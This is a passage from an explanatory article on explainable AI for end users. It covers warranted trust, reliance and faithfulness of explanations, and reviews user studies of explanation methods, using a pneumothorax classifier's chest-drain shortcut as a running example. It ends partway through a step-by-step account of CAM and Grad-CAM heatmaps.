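# Explainable AI for users: understanding, warranted trust and the limits of explanations based on activations

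## What explainable AI is meant to give its users

Explainable AI (XAI) is research and tools that aim to make a model's decisions understandable to the people who build the model, use it or are affected by its results. An engineer who is puzzled by a decision can inspect the code or retrain the model. An end user is a person who acts on a model's output and need not know any machine learning. End users must decide what to do using only the output and whatever explanation comes with it.

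A radiologist is working through a queue of chest X-rays. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) has scored every scan for pneumothorax, a collapse of the lung caused by air leaking into the space around it. One scan scores 0.93 out of 1, and the radiologist has to decide whether to move that patient to the front of the queue.

The score could be right but based on the wrong feature of the X-ray. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is visible on the X-ray, so drains and pneumothorax appear together in many training datasets (Seah, 2021). *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most of the pneumothorax X-rays in its data contained a drain, and that the classifier did far worse on those without one than its overall results suggested.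 Patients without a drain matter most, because those with one are already being treated. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that model confidence was consistently higher when a drain was in the image, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still uses this problem as a test case, with training data in which 75% of the pneumothorax images contain a drain.

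The radiologist therefore needs to know whether the classifier based the 0.93 on the edge of the lung or on a tube, and whether she can depend on the classifier for a patient like this one.

### The aim, as DARPA stated it

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, drew up a programme on questions of this kind in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective contractors, Gunning (2016) wrote that the aim was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. The intended users were people who depend on a system's decisions or recommendations and so need to know the reasons for them.

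The word "appropriately" matters because, if the goal were only to increase trust, an explanation that persuaded the radiologist to accept every flag would be a complete success.

Gunning listed six things such a user wants to know: why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. For the flagged scan, answering the first two means establishing whether the lung edge or the tube raised the score. No explanation of a single scan can show when the classifier fails, because that depends on how it performs on other patients, above all those without drains. The briefing called for explanations of individual decisions and also for a sense of the system's overall strengths and weaknesses, so that the user could anticipate its behaviour.

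The programme was also meant to test explanations on people. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha argued that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps its human users, though they conceded that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient. Their plan included experiments with and without explanations, and measures of the user's satisfaction, mental model (the user's working picture of how the system behaves), task performance and trust.

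According to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's last manager, about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. They preferred systems that gave explanations to systems that gave only decisions. Improving performance was harder, because the task had to be difficult enough for an explanation to help, and the mental effort of interpreting the explanation could lower performance. Turek also reported that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, though a later experiment with clinicians casts some doubt on this. The programme ended without a universal method or the computational theory of explanation it had commissioned. The team responsible for the theory produced descriptive models instead.

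Ten years after Gunning's briefing, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of the field, describe the aim as giving everyone with a stake in a model, from its developers to its end users, the means to understand its behaviour and the reasons for its outputs. This definition no longer includes trust, and their checklist for new papers gives "helps trust" as an example of a vague claim to avoid. They ask that explanations be understandable and that users be able to act on them, and they doubt that the field checks for either. They had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 56% as claiming to test whether explanations match the model and 11% as including a study with users. These figures are rough, since the language model agreed with the researchers' own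 answers on 88% of a small sample of 25. Still, of 34 practitioners the same team surveyed, 58.8% named enhancing trust as a goal of their explanations.

### Layers, activations and two ways to explain

The classifier in the radiologist's queue is a neural network. Its input is an X-ray, represented as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights (multipliers set during training), applies a simple non-linear function, and outputs a new list of numbers to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They differ from scan to scan, while the weights stay fixed after training.

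The last step is simple enough to write out. In DenseNet-121, a network that researchers often use for chest X-rays, the layer before the output holds 1,024 activations. Call them h₁ to h₁₀₂₄. For each disease the prediction layer computes

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄ + b)

where the w's are weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

A made-up example shows how the score could go wrong. Suppose h₁ is large when a drain is visible, h₂ is large when the lung edge has pulled away from the chest wall, and the other terms cancel out. Let w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1.5 and b = −1.2. For the flagged scan, h₁ = 1.8 and h₂ = 0.1, so the sum is 2.55 and p is 0.93. If h₁ is set to zero, as if there were no drain, p falls to 0.26, so the drain produced the flag. Real activations are seldom this easy to interpret, because nobody has labelled the 1,024 numbers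 and a single number rarely stands for one thing.

An activation-based explanation reads numbers like h₁ and h₂ and turns them into something a person can use. It may be a heatmap, which is an overlay marking the regions of the scan said to matter for the output, or a list of named concepts, or a sentence that a second model writes about the activations. Other explanations never open the network and use only its inputs and outputs:

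- LIME makes many altered copies of the scan, records the score for each, and fits a simple model that approximates how the score responds to changes near the original.
- SHAP divides the score among the parts of the input, according to how much each part adds on average when it joins different combinations of the others.
- A counterfactual explanation is a minimal change to the input that would alter the prediction, for example the same scan with the tube erased and the flag gone.

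Gunning and Aha similarly distinguished "deep explanation", meaning techniques that work with a network's own features, from "model induction", meaning techniques for experimenting on any model as a black box.

LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so a hospital can use it even if all it can do is send scans to a vendor's server and receive scores back. Reading activations requires access to the network itself, but it can expose intermediate steps that no list of inputs and outputs contains. Input-output methods start from changes in the score, so they have some connection to the decision, at least for the altered inputs they tried. By contrast, reading an activation shows that a value was present, but not whether it affected the decision.

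### Transparency, understanding and trust

A vendor could publish all the network's weights and every activation for the flagged scan. This would make the model completely transparent, in the sense that information about how it works is available, but the radiologist would understand no more than before. Gunning and Aha chose the word "explainable" over "transparent" with this in mind. Older AI systems, which reasoned by explicit logical rules, could print every step of their reasoning, but users still didn't understand them as well as they needed to.

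One practical sign that a user understands a classifier is that she can predict what it will do with the next scan. Trust is her belief that she can depend on the classifier for a given task, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. She can trust the classifier without understanding it, as most people trust their car brakes, and her trust can be misplaced. Trust is warranted when it exists because the model is dependable for the task and would fall if the model were not. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging, four of which linked explanations to higher trust. That result alone doesn't show whether the explanations were good or only persuasive, because trust could have risen just as much if the classifiers had been relying on tubes in the images instead of signs of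 disease.

An explanation's faithfulness is similarly distinct from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how right it looks to a person. A heatmap that highlights the lung edge is highly plausible to a radiologist because that is where she would look. If the score actually came from the tube, the heatmap is unfaithful, and its plausibility makes it more misleading. Conversely, a heatmap that highlights the tube may be faithful even though it looks absurd.

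An explanation can also be faithful to the model without being useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion the radiologist had already found on a mammogram, but adds nothing about risk, diagnosis or what to do next. Their other example is a counterfactual that is accurate about the model but would require the person to be younger.

### Four conditions

For the radiologist's purposes, an explanation has done its job when it meets four conditions:

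1. The explanation is true of the model.
2. It concerns what produced this decision.
3. The user understands it.
4. The user then relies on the model more when it is right than when it is wrong.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold.

An explanation that is understood but false can still mislead its user. A tool might correctly find that h₁ drove the 0.93 but label h₁ "displaced lung edge" when it responds to tubes. The radiologist understands the label, and she may handle flagged scans sensibly, because it prompts her to look for a displaced edge and she accepts a flag only where she finds one. The false label does its harm on the scans that the classifier did *not* flag. Because she believes that the classifier tracks lung edges, she will take a low score as reassurance about a patient with an untreated collapse and no drain, the kind of patient the classifier tends to miss.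 Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user wants to know only whether to rely on one particular output. That exception arguably covers the flagged scan, but it does not cover the rest of the queue.

An explanation can also be true without showing what affected the score. If the classifier has an activation h₃ that tracks the patient's sex, but its weight w₃ is zero, a tool that reads h₃ can correctly report that the network's activations carry the patient's sex, even though h₃ has no effect on the score. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) made this argument about real chest X-ray classifiers in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. Earlier researchers had frozen a network that detects disease, replaced its prediction layer and trained the new layer to predict the patient's race. When this worked,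 they concluded that such models were likely to be using race in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues object that the new layer learns its own weights, so its success shows only that the information is present, and the original prediction layer may ignore it. They compare the method to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity, because a negative result rules out that the model uses race, while a positive result doesn't establish that it does.

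The same goes for a report that reads "chest drain present" on a scan the classifier flagged because of the lung edge alone. The report does no harm if the radiologist takes it only as an observation about the scan and confirms the collapse herself, but it is wrong as an explanation of why the classifier flagged the scan.

Now suppose the explanation is both true and relevant. A heatmap marks a patch at the side of the chest, and the pixels in that patch did produce the score. The patch contains both the tube and a stretch of lung edge. Because the heatmap shows only the location, the viewer has to infer which feature mattered, and a radiologist who has spent years examining lung edges will probably assume it was the lung edge. She has misunderstood a correct explanation, though her own reading of the scan may still lead her to treat the flag correctly. This kind of confusion is a concern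 in practice. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, half of whom received heatmaps along with the model's ratings of chest X-rays. Biased models could mislead clinicians even when they had heatmaps meant to reveal the bias. The study's first author, Sarah Jabbour, told the University of Michigan that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". The experiment's result is in tension with Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Perhaps they do so only when the user can recognize the error in the form the explanation gives it.

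A radiologist can understand a true and relevant explanation and still rely on the model too little or too much. If she learns that the score depends on the chest drain, she might dismiss every flag on a patient who has one, including patients whose lungs are still collapsed. Or, late in a shift, she might stop checking flags that come with a sensible explanation. The second error is over-reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is wrong.

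A DARPA-sponsored study, *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021), looked at reliance directly. Seven radiology residents and a medical student saw a classifier's diagnoses of pneumothorax scans with heatmaps, and in some trials with example images as well. The classifier was right on exactly half of the scans. Participants said whether they would certify it for similar images, and did so in 46 of 64 cases where it was right and 25 of 64 where it was wrong. This is the pattern the fourth condition requires, and Folke and colleagues take it as a sign of appropriate trust. But it is weak evidence that the explanations were responsible, because no group worked without explanations and certification mostly followed whether the participant agreed with the diagnosis. Participants gave agreement as their reason for 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications. Radiologists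 who ignored the heatmaps and relied on their own reading of the scans could have produced similar numbers.

Studies comparing AI with and without explanations have had mixed results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists searched 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Those with an explainable AI reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on diseased and on healthy cases) of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those with the AI's output alone. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first unaided, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap added. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heatmap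 raised it to 88.5%, a further increase that was not statistically significant.

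## Measuring whether users understand a model and trust it when they should

The neurosurgeon and radiologist studies evaluated explanations by the accuracy of people's final decisions. Much of the research instead uses people's own ratings of how far they trust the model or how well they understand it. The same explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another, so an evaluator has to decide what the explanation is for before choosing a test.

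*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) lists five purposes for explanations: winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it, improving the model, and helping everyone involved to learn over the longer term. A vendor who wants hospitals to adopt a classifier and a radiologist who wants to catch its mistakes could need quite different explanations. A trust questionnaire suits the vendor's purpose but is a poor test for the radiologist, because it doesn't measure whether her trust is warranted.

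### Appropriate reliance and warranted trust

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Trust influences whether people rely on a system but doesn't determine it. A radiologist may trust a classifier and still read every scan herself because reading is quick, or distrust it and follow it anyway because she is tired at the end of a long shift.

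The goal is appropriate reliance, which means using automation where it is capable and not using it where it isn't. Trust supports this best when it matches the system's actual capability (calibration), when a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust (resolution), and when it attaches to particular functions or situations, not just to the system as a whole (specificity). Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of patients with a chest drain and 60% of patients without one, and the two groups are equally common. A radiologist who expects it to be right about 78% of the time for every patient has a good estimate of the average, but she will trust it too little for patients with a drain and too much for patients without one.

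A user's level of trust can also be right by accident. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) address this in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* by defining warranted trust, as the previous section did, as trust caused by the model's trustworthiness. They add that trust must concern a stated contract, for example that the model will detect a collapsed lung whether or not the patient has a drain. A model is trustworthy if it can meet that contract.

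Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. Her trust may be appropriate for the current model, since well-funded teams tend to build both good interfaces and good models. But it is unwarranted, because she would go on trusting the model if an update quietly made it worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) draws the same distinction, noting that warranted trust should mostly be appropriate but appropriate trust need not be warranted.

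The definition also covers distrust. Jacovi and colleagues argue that explainable AI should increase users' distrust of a model that cannot keep its contract. If a heatmap shows the radiologist that the classifier responds to tubes, and she stops treating low scores as reassuring for patients without drains, the explanation has succeeded by lowering her trust. Researchers who ranked explanations by average trust would count this one as a failure.

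An explanation can even make a poor model usable. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a yes/no classifier that is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then shows the user a pattern in its errors, so she can tell which kinds of case it tends to get right. The classifier's accuracy hasn't changed, but she now has grounds for trusting it on some cases and ignoring it on others, which is the specificity that Lee and See wanted.

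The causal definition leads to an experiment. Researchers measure users' trust, change how good the model is, for example by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right, and then measure trust again. The more users' trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Researchers cannot learn this from a single measurement, however well they word the question.

Jacovi and colleagues add that the user must have something at stake. A participant who can easily answer a question herself isn't depending on the model, so her trust rating means little. Of the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language-processing models, they judged that only two or three required enough effort and had serious enough consequences for a study of trust to make sense.

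### What researchers measure

The most direct test of understanding is to show people new inputs and ask them what the model will output. Researchers then compare people who studied explanations with people who saw only the model's answers. But anyone who knows the task can score well without knowing anything about the model. If a classifier is right on 80% of scans, a radiologist who is always right and assumes the classifier agrees with her will predict 80% of its outputs. The informative cases are the ones where the model is wrong, because predicting its errors takes some knowledge of the model. Jacovi and colleagues regard this kind of prediction as a useful proxy for whether trust is serving its purpose of letting users anticipate the model, though it does not show that users trust the model.

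In a harder version, the user predicts how the output will change when the input changes. The researcher shows the user a scan with its score and asks what would happen if someone erased the drain from the image. For the made-up classifier in the previous section, the right answer is that the flag would disappear. A user who has only noticed that sick patients get high scores would do well on ordinary scans but get this question wrong.

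To measure reliance, researchers record how often people accept the model's answer, and they count the cases where the model is right separately from those where it is wrong. Rejecting a right answer is under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance. The counts are easier to interpret if participants give their own answer before they see the model's, since otherwise a person who would have said the same thing anyway looks as if she is relying on the model. The study by Folke and colleagues had this problem. For numerical judgements there is a standard measure called weight of advice:

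weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (model's answer − first answer)

If someone first values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees the model's estimate of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million, her weight is 0.25 because she moved a quarter of the way to the model's estimate. But committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice, and many real users will see the model's output before they form a view.

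Final accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct after the person has considered the model's output. It is the most important measure for patients. Evaluators should compare it with the accuracy of the person alone and of the model alone, because a team that is less accurate than its model has gained no accuracy from the human.

Questionnaires are the cheapest and most common method. Of the 90 studies in a meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis (2025), *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, 60 measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. Trust is an attitude, so it is reasonable to ask people about it. Behaviour is an imperfect substitute because people sometimes accept recommendations from a system they distrust. But people's own ratings cannot show whether their trust is warranted or whether they understand the model.

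### One explanation, several verdicts

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Users work through these questions without explanations, and then the same users work through a comparable set with explanations. Because the questions are yes/no, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
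| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 82 | 92 |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 80% |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 82 | 80 |

Without the explanation, the users accept 72 right answers and reject 10 wrong ones, for a total of 82 correct decisions. With it, they accept 76 right answers and reject 4 wrong ones, for a total of 80, which is no better than the model would do alone. They now accept four in five of the model's mistakes. A vendor could still truthfully report that the explanation raised acceptance by ten percentage points and cut under-reliance from 10% to 5%.

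Final accuracy has a blind spot of its own. Let p be the share of cases the model gets right, r the share of right answers that users accept, and w the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

final accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

In the example, the explanation raises r by 0.05 and w by 0.30. This improves final accuracy only if 0.05p is greater than 0.30(1 − p), which happens when p is above about 0.86. If the model were right on 90% of cases and people behaved exactly as before, final accuracy would rise from 86% to 87.5%. The explanation would look helpful, but users would still accept 80% of the model's errors and be less accurate than the model alone. A different mix of patients could then lower p enough to turn the gain into a loss, even if the explanation and the users stayed the same. It is therefore worth reporting r and w separately, whether or not final accuracy improves.

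Measuring w, the share of wrong answers that users accept, requires many wrong answers. With 20 per condition, even an increase from 10 accepted to 16 could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10 if the cases are treated as independent. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only five errors per hundred cases, so researchers often add errors, as Folke and colleagues did. However, participants may notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work.

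### Seeing inside the model without catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether transparency helps users. Across several preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The models all made the same predictions, but some used two features of an apartment and others used eight. Participants saw either the weight the model gave to each feature or only a black box. They first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

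Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, so by that measure they understood it. But they did not follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. Participants who could see a model's weights were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes on unusual apartments than those who saw a black box. The researchers suspected that the weights overloaded participants with information, so they paid less attention to what was odd about the apartment.

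Transparency improved users' understanding of the model, at least for the small model, but that understanding didn't make them better at deciding when to rely on it. This is a problem for judging an explanation only by whether people can predict the model, because a user can know what price the model will give for an unusual apartment without noticing that the price is wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues studied reliance more directly in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Earlier studies had often found that explanations improved decisions, but their AI was more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people defer to it would have raised their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants, who could therefore improve only by telling its good answers from its bad ones. The participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and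 answered questions from a law school admission test.

People working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Seeing explanations as well as the AI's answer and confidence did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The invented numbers in the 100-case example show the same pattern. The study's finding, like that of the experiment with hospital clinicians, is hard to reconcile with the report from DARPA's programme that explanations help more when the AI is wrong.

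Both studies are five years old and use models that are simple by current standards. Their designs are still sound because they compare what people do with and without an explanation and check the result against a known answer, two steps that much of the newer work omits.

### When better understanding lowers trust

If a model is bad, a good explanation of it should reduce trust. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* with a model that recommended whether to grant loans. The model strongly favoured men, approving 24% of them and 1.4% of women on a test set. The main comparison involved 438 people, most of them not experts in machine learning. Each saw seven scenarios, one of which showed, side by side, a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different decisions.

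Each participant saw the same decisions through one of six displays. Three came from LIME and SHAP. ELI5 lists each feature's contribution in a coloured table, and Anchors gives an if-then rule. Ceteris-paribus profiles plot how the output would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. The comprehension score came from questions about what the model would decide for the person shown, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed towards yes or no. The scores for perceived bias and trust came from ratings and yes/no statements. The average scores were as follows.

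| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People trusted the model most when they saw the two displays they understood least. A company that tested these displays with a trust questionnaire would pick the ceteris-paribus profiles, which were also the worst at helping people notice the bias.

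Across participants, comprehension and trust had a correlation of −0.28 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). Perceived bias statistically accounted for almost all of this. People who understood the model better saw more bias in it, and people who saw more bias trusted it less. With perceived bias held constant, comprehension had no significant effect on trust. This model was biased and the better displays revealed it, so the result doesn't mean that understanding a model generally lowers trust in it.

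Kaufman and colleagues then ran three controlled comparisons, bringing the total to 818 participants. They report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Adding explicit numbers to the ceteris-paribus profiles improved comprehension (d = 0.68) and lowered trust (d = −0.26). This makes it much harder to argue that the correlation was due only to differences between participants.

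Next they kept a single, easily understood display and replaced the biased model with a fairer one. Trust rose (d = 0.44). This is close to the experiment that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, but with different people for the two models. Trust followed the quality of the model, so at least some of it was warranted. However, the fairer model was slightly less accurate, at 79.0% against 81.4%, and the trust score included the statement "This model is accurate." The rise was warranted if the contract is to treat men and women alike, but trust should have fallen if the contract is accuracy. A single trust score can't distinguish the two, which is a good reason to ask people what they trust the model to do.

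The last comparison used the same biased model with two different displays. One had features associated with low perceived bias in the earlier results, and the other was simpler, to make the bias easier to see. People who saw the first display trusted the model more (d = 0.20), with almost no difference in comprehension. The extra trust was unwarranted because the model hadn't improved. This increase in trust was a little under half the size of the gain from making the model fairer, and presumably much easier to achieve.

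Self-interest also affected trust. People trusted the model far more when they thought it would give them a loan, or when they thought it would rightly refuse them one (d = 1.26 for the two combined). An explanation can't do much about this source of trust, but a questionnaire will still measure it.

The study measured trust but not reliance, because participants never had to act on the model's recommendations. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory simply because its features included sex and age. The comprehension questions mostly tested whether people could read a chart of the decision in front of them, which is easier than predicting a new one. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the questions suited some displays better than others, since ceteris-paribus profiles are not mainly designed to show which feature matters most. Participants might have done better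 with those profiles on questions about changed inputs. That probably would not change the result of adding numbers to the profiles, however, because the type of chart stayed the same in that comparison.

### What ratings leave untested

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants how well they understood the model and compared the answers with their comprehension scores. The correlation was 0.33, so self-assessment accounted for about 11% of the variation in measured comprehension.

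That is a problem for studies that measure nothing else. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether text written by a language model makes charts from explainability tools easier for ordinary users. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the charts and background on each task, and had it write a short guide to each chart. Then 128 people went through seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attack risk and defects in circuit boards. They did so twice, once with only the charts and once with the text added, in random order. After each scenario, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

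Users in this study *felt* better informed when a SHAP plot came with a paragraph of plain English. Average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both effects are statistically solid. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but the gains were slightly larger among those 75, and an earlier run with 63 people and text from GPT-4o gave similar results. The people who used explainability tools least gained the most.

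The study didn't test whether participants were better informed, since no one had to predict an output, spot an error or decide whether to follow a recommendation. It also didn't vary the quality of the models, so it can't show whether the text would have lowered trust in a bad one. Perceived understanding statistically accounted for 0.24 points of the 0.26-point increase in trust. Truss and colleagues point out that the text may have helped people understand, or a logical-sounding account may have given them the illusion of understanding. Martens and colleagues describe the same risk, that users who wrongly believe they understand a model's logic will trust its flawed outputs.

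The prompt for the text is another reason for caution. The language model was instructed to present each chart as decision support, to finish with how the chart helps real users, and to include relevant accuracy improvements where it had them. Participants read in the guide to the circuit-board heatmap that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to trust the tool, but it doesn't explain the model's decision. This scenario also had one of the two largest gains in trust, so some of the effect on trust might have come from such performance claims. Testing a version without them would help settle this, as would testing one in which the text described the wrong chart.

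Truss and colleagues recommend comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of actual reliance before anyone uses such text where the stakes are high. Whether a 0.26-point rise in trust is good or bad depends on whether the models are dependable, which the ratings don't measure.

The meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis suffers from this ambiguity on a larger scale. They searched for studies of explainability and trust published between 2017 and 2024, found 1,305, and kept 90 that met their statistical criteria. Pooling these gave a correlation of 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The relationship is real but small. Squaring the correlation suggests that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. (Atf and Lewis call the relationship weak in some places and moderate in others. By the thresholds they give, it is weak.)

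The studies' results also vary widely around the average, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Given the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.38. They also describe 30 of the 90 studies as using qualitative methods such as interviews, which is puzzling because such methods do not usually produce a correlation.

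Even a flawless version of this analysis would not show whether explanations work. Its definition of trust deliberately includes both trust that people reach after seeing all the relevant information and trust that someone has instilled by showing them selected data. It also pools good models with bad ones. In the loan study, the right relationship between understanding and trust was negative, and adding such a result would lower the average and make explanations look less effective. A more useful meta-analysis would test whether explanations widen the gap between people's trust in good models and their trust in bad ones. Few studies vary model quality, so the data for this may not exist yet.

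### Making answers cheaper to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people decide, more or less sensibly, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. If reading the explanation is as much work as doing the task, people will skip it and accept the answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking the answer less work than doing the task. The paper therefore disputes the idea, which the results so far might suggest, that explanations mostly persuade.

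They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze takes time, but if the AI highlights its route, anyone can trace the line and see whether it runs through a wall. On hard mazes, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit. On easy mazes, the explanation made little difference because people could check the answer without it. Explanations that were harder to read helped less. Over-reliance also fell when participants stood to earn more for a correct answer.

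This accounts for much of the earlier evidence. Users who know the weights of a price model still don't know what an apartment is worth, so the weights don't help them detect a wrong price. Highlighted words in a review point to evidence, but the reader still has to judge the sentiment, and the AI can highlight equally convincing words for the wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the disappointing results in the literature.

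Mazes are an unusually favourable case, however, because people can check a route against the walls. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024), a review of studies of AI-assisted decisions, also argues that an explanation helps people outperform the AI only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. But it concludes that most explanations don't allow this, and that for many tasks it may be impossible, however faithfully the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A classifier's reasoning about a scan, for example, contains nothing that people can use to check the answer as they can use the walls of a maze.

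Work on language models supports the argument, with qualifications. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Supporting details made participants rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect, much as Bansal and colleagues had found. But participants relied less on incorrect answers when the response came with sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources give people something to check outside the model, and inconsistencies are an easily noticed warning, but a coherent explanation of a wrong answer provides neither.

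An explanation can help the radiologist in two ways. It can make a single flag easier to check. Being told that the score came from the edge of the left lung does this if she can look there and see whether the lung has collapsed, but a list of internal values does not. An explanation can also help her recognize when the classifier is likely to fail. Learning that the classifier depends on drains won't show whether a particular flag is right, but it gives her a reason to read the scans of patients without drains more carefully. A maze experiment tests only the first kind of help. To test the second, researchers would need to let users study the explanations, give them new patients with and without drains, and count how many of the classifier's errors they accept in each group.

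## Heatmaps made from activations

Heatmaps are the usual way to show a radiologist which part of a scan a classifier depended on. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 clinician studies, which used explanation methods 101 times in total. Gradient-based methods, most of which produce heatmaps, account for 45 of those uses, and Grad-CAM alone accounts for 20.

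Grad-CAM's arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and working through it shows when the heatmap is exact and when it can highlight a region that counted against the diagnosis.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

The radiologist's classifier is a convolutional neural network, which slides many small filters across an image, each responding to certain patterns. A feature map is the grid of activations that records how strongly one filter responded at each position, so a layer with 1,024 filters produces 1,024 feature maps. These grids are coarse by the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier that several of the studies below use, they are 14 by 14 cells.

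DenseNet-121, whose prediction layer appears in the first section, reduces each of its last feature maps to a single average, giving the activations h₁ to h₁₀₂₄. This step, called global average pooling, discards position, so a tube anywhere in the scan can make h₁ large.

Class activation mapping (CAM), a method that Zhou and colleagues devised, recovers the position by doing the same sums in a different order. Let Aₖ(i,j) be the activation in row i and column j of feature map k, let Z be the number of cells, and let s be the score before σ squeezes it into a probability. Then

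s = Σₖ wₖhₖ + b, where hₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j)

Addition works in any order, so the network could equally well combine the feature maps first and average afterwards:

s = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i,j) + b, where M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(i,j)

M(i,j) is the sum of every filter's response at position (i,j), each multiplied by that filter's weight. CAM colours each cell according to its value of M. The score equals b plus the average of M over all the cells, so for this kind of network the map is a complete breakdown of the score by position.

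CAM works only if the network ends in this way. An engineer who wanted to use it on VGG-16 would have to replace the final layers and retrain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compared the two versions on a standard set of photographs and found that the modified network misclassified 33.4% of them, against 30.4% for the original. Their own method avoids retraining by using gradients in place of the weights wₖ. It has six steps:

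1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every activation in those maps. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that one activation rose slightly and the others in the layer stayed the same.
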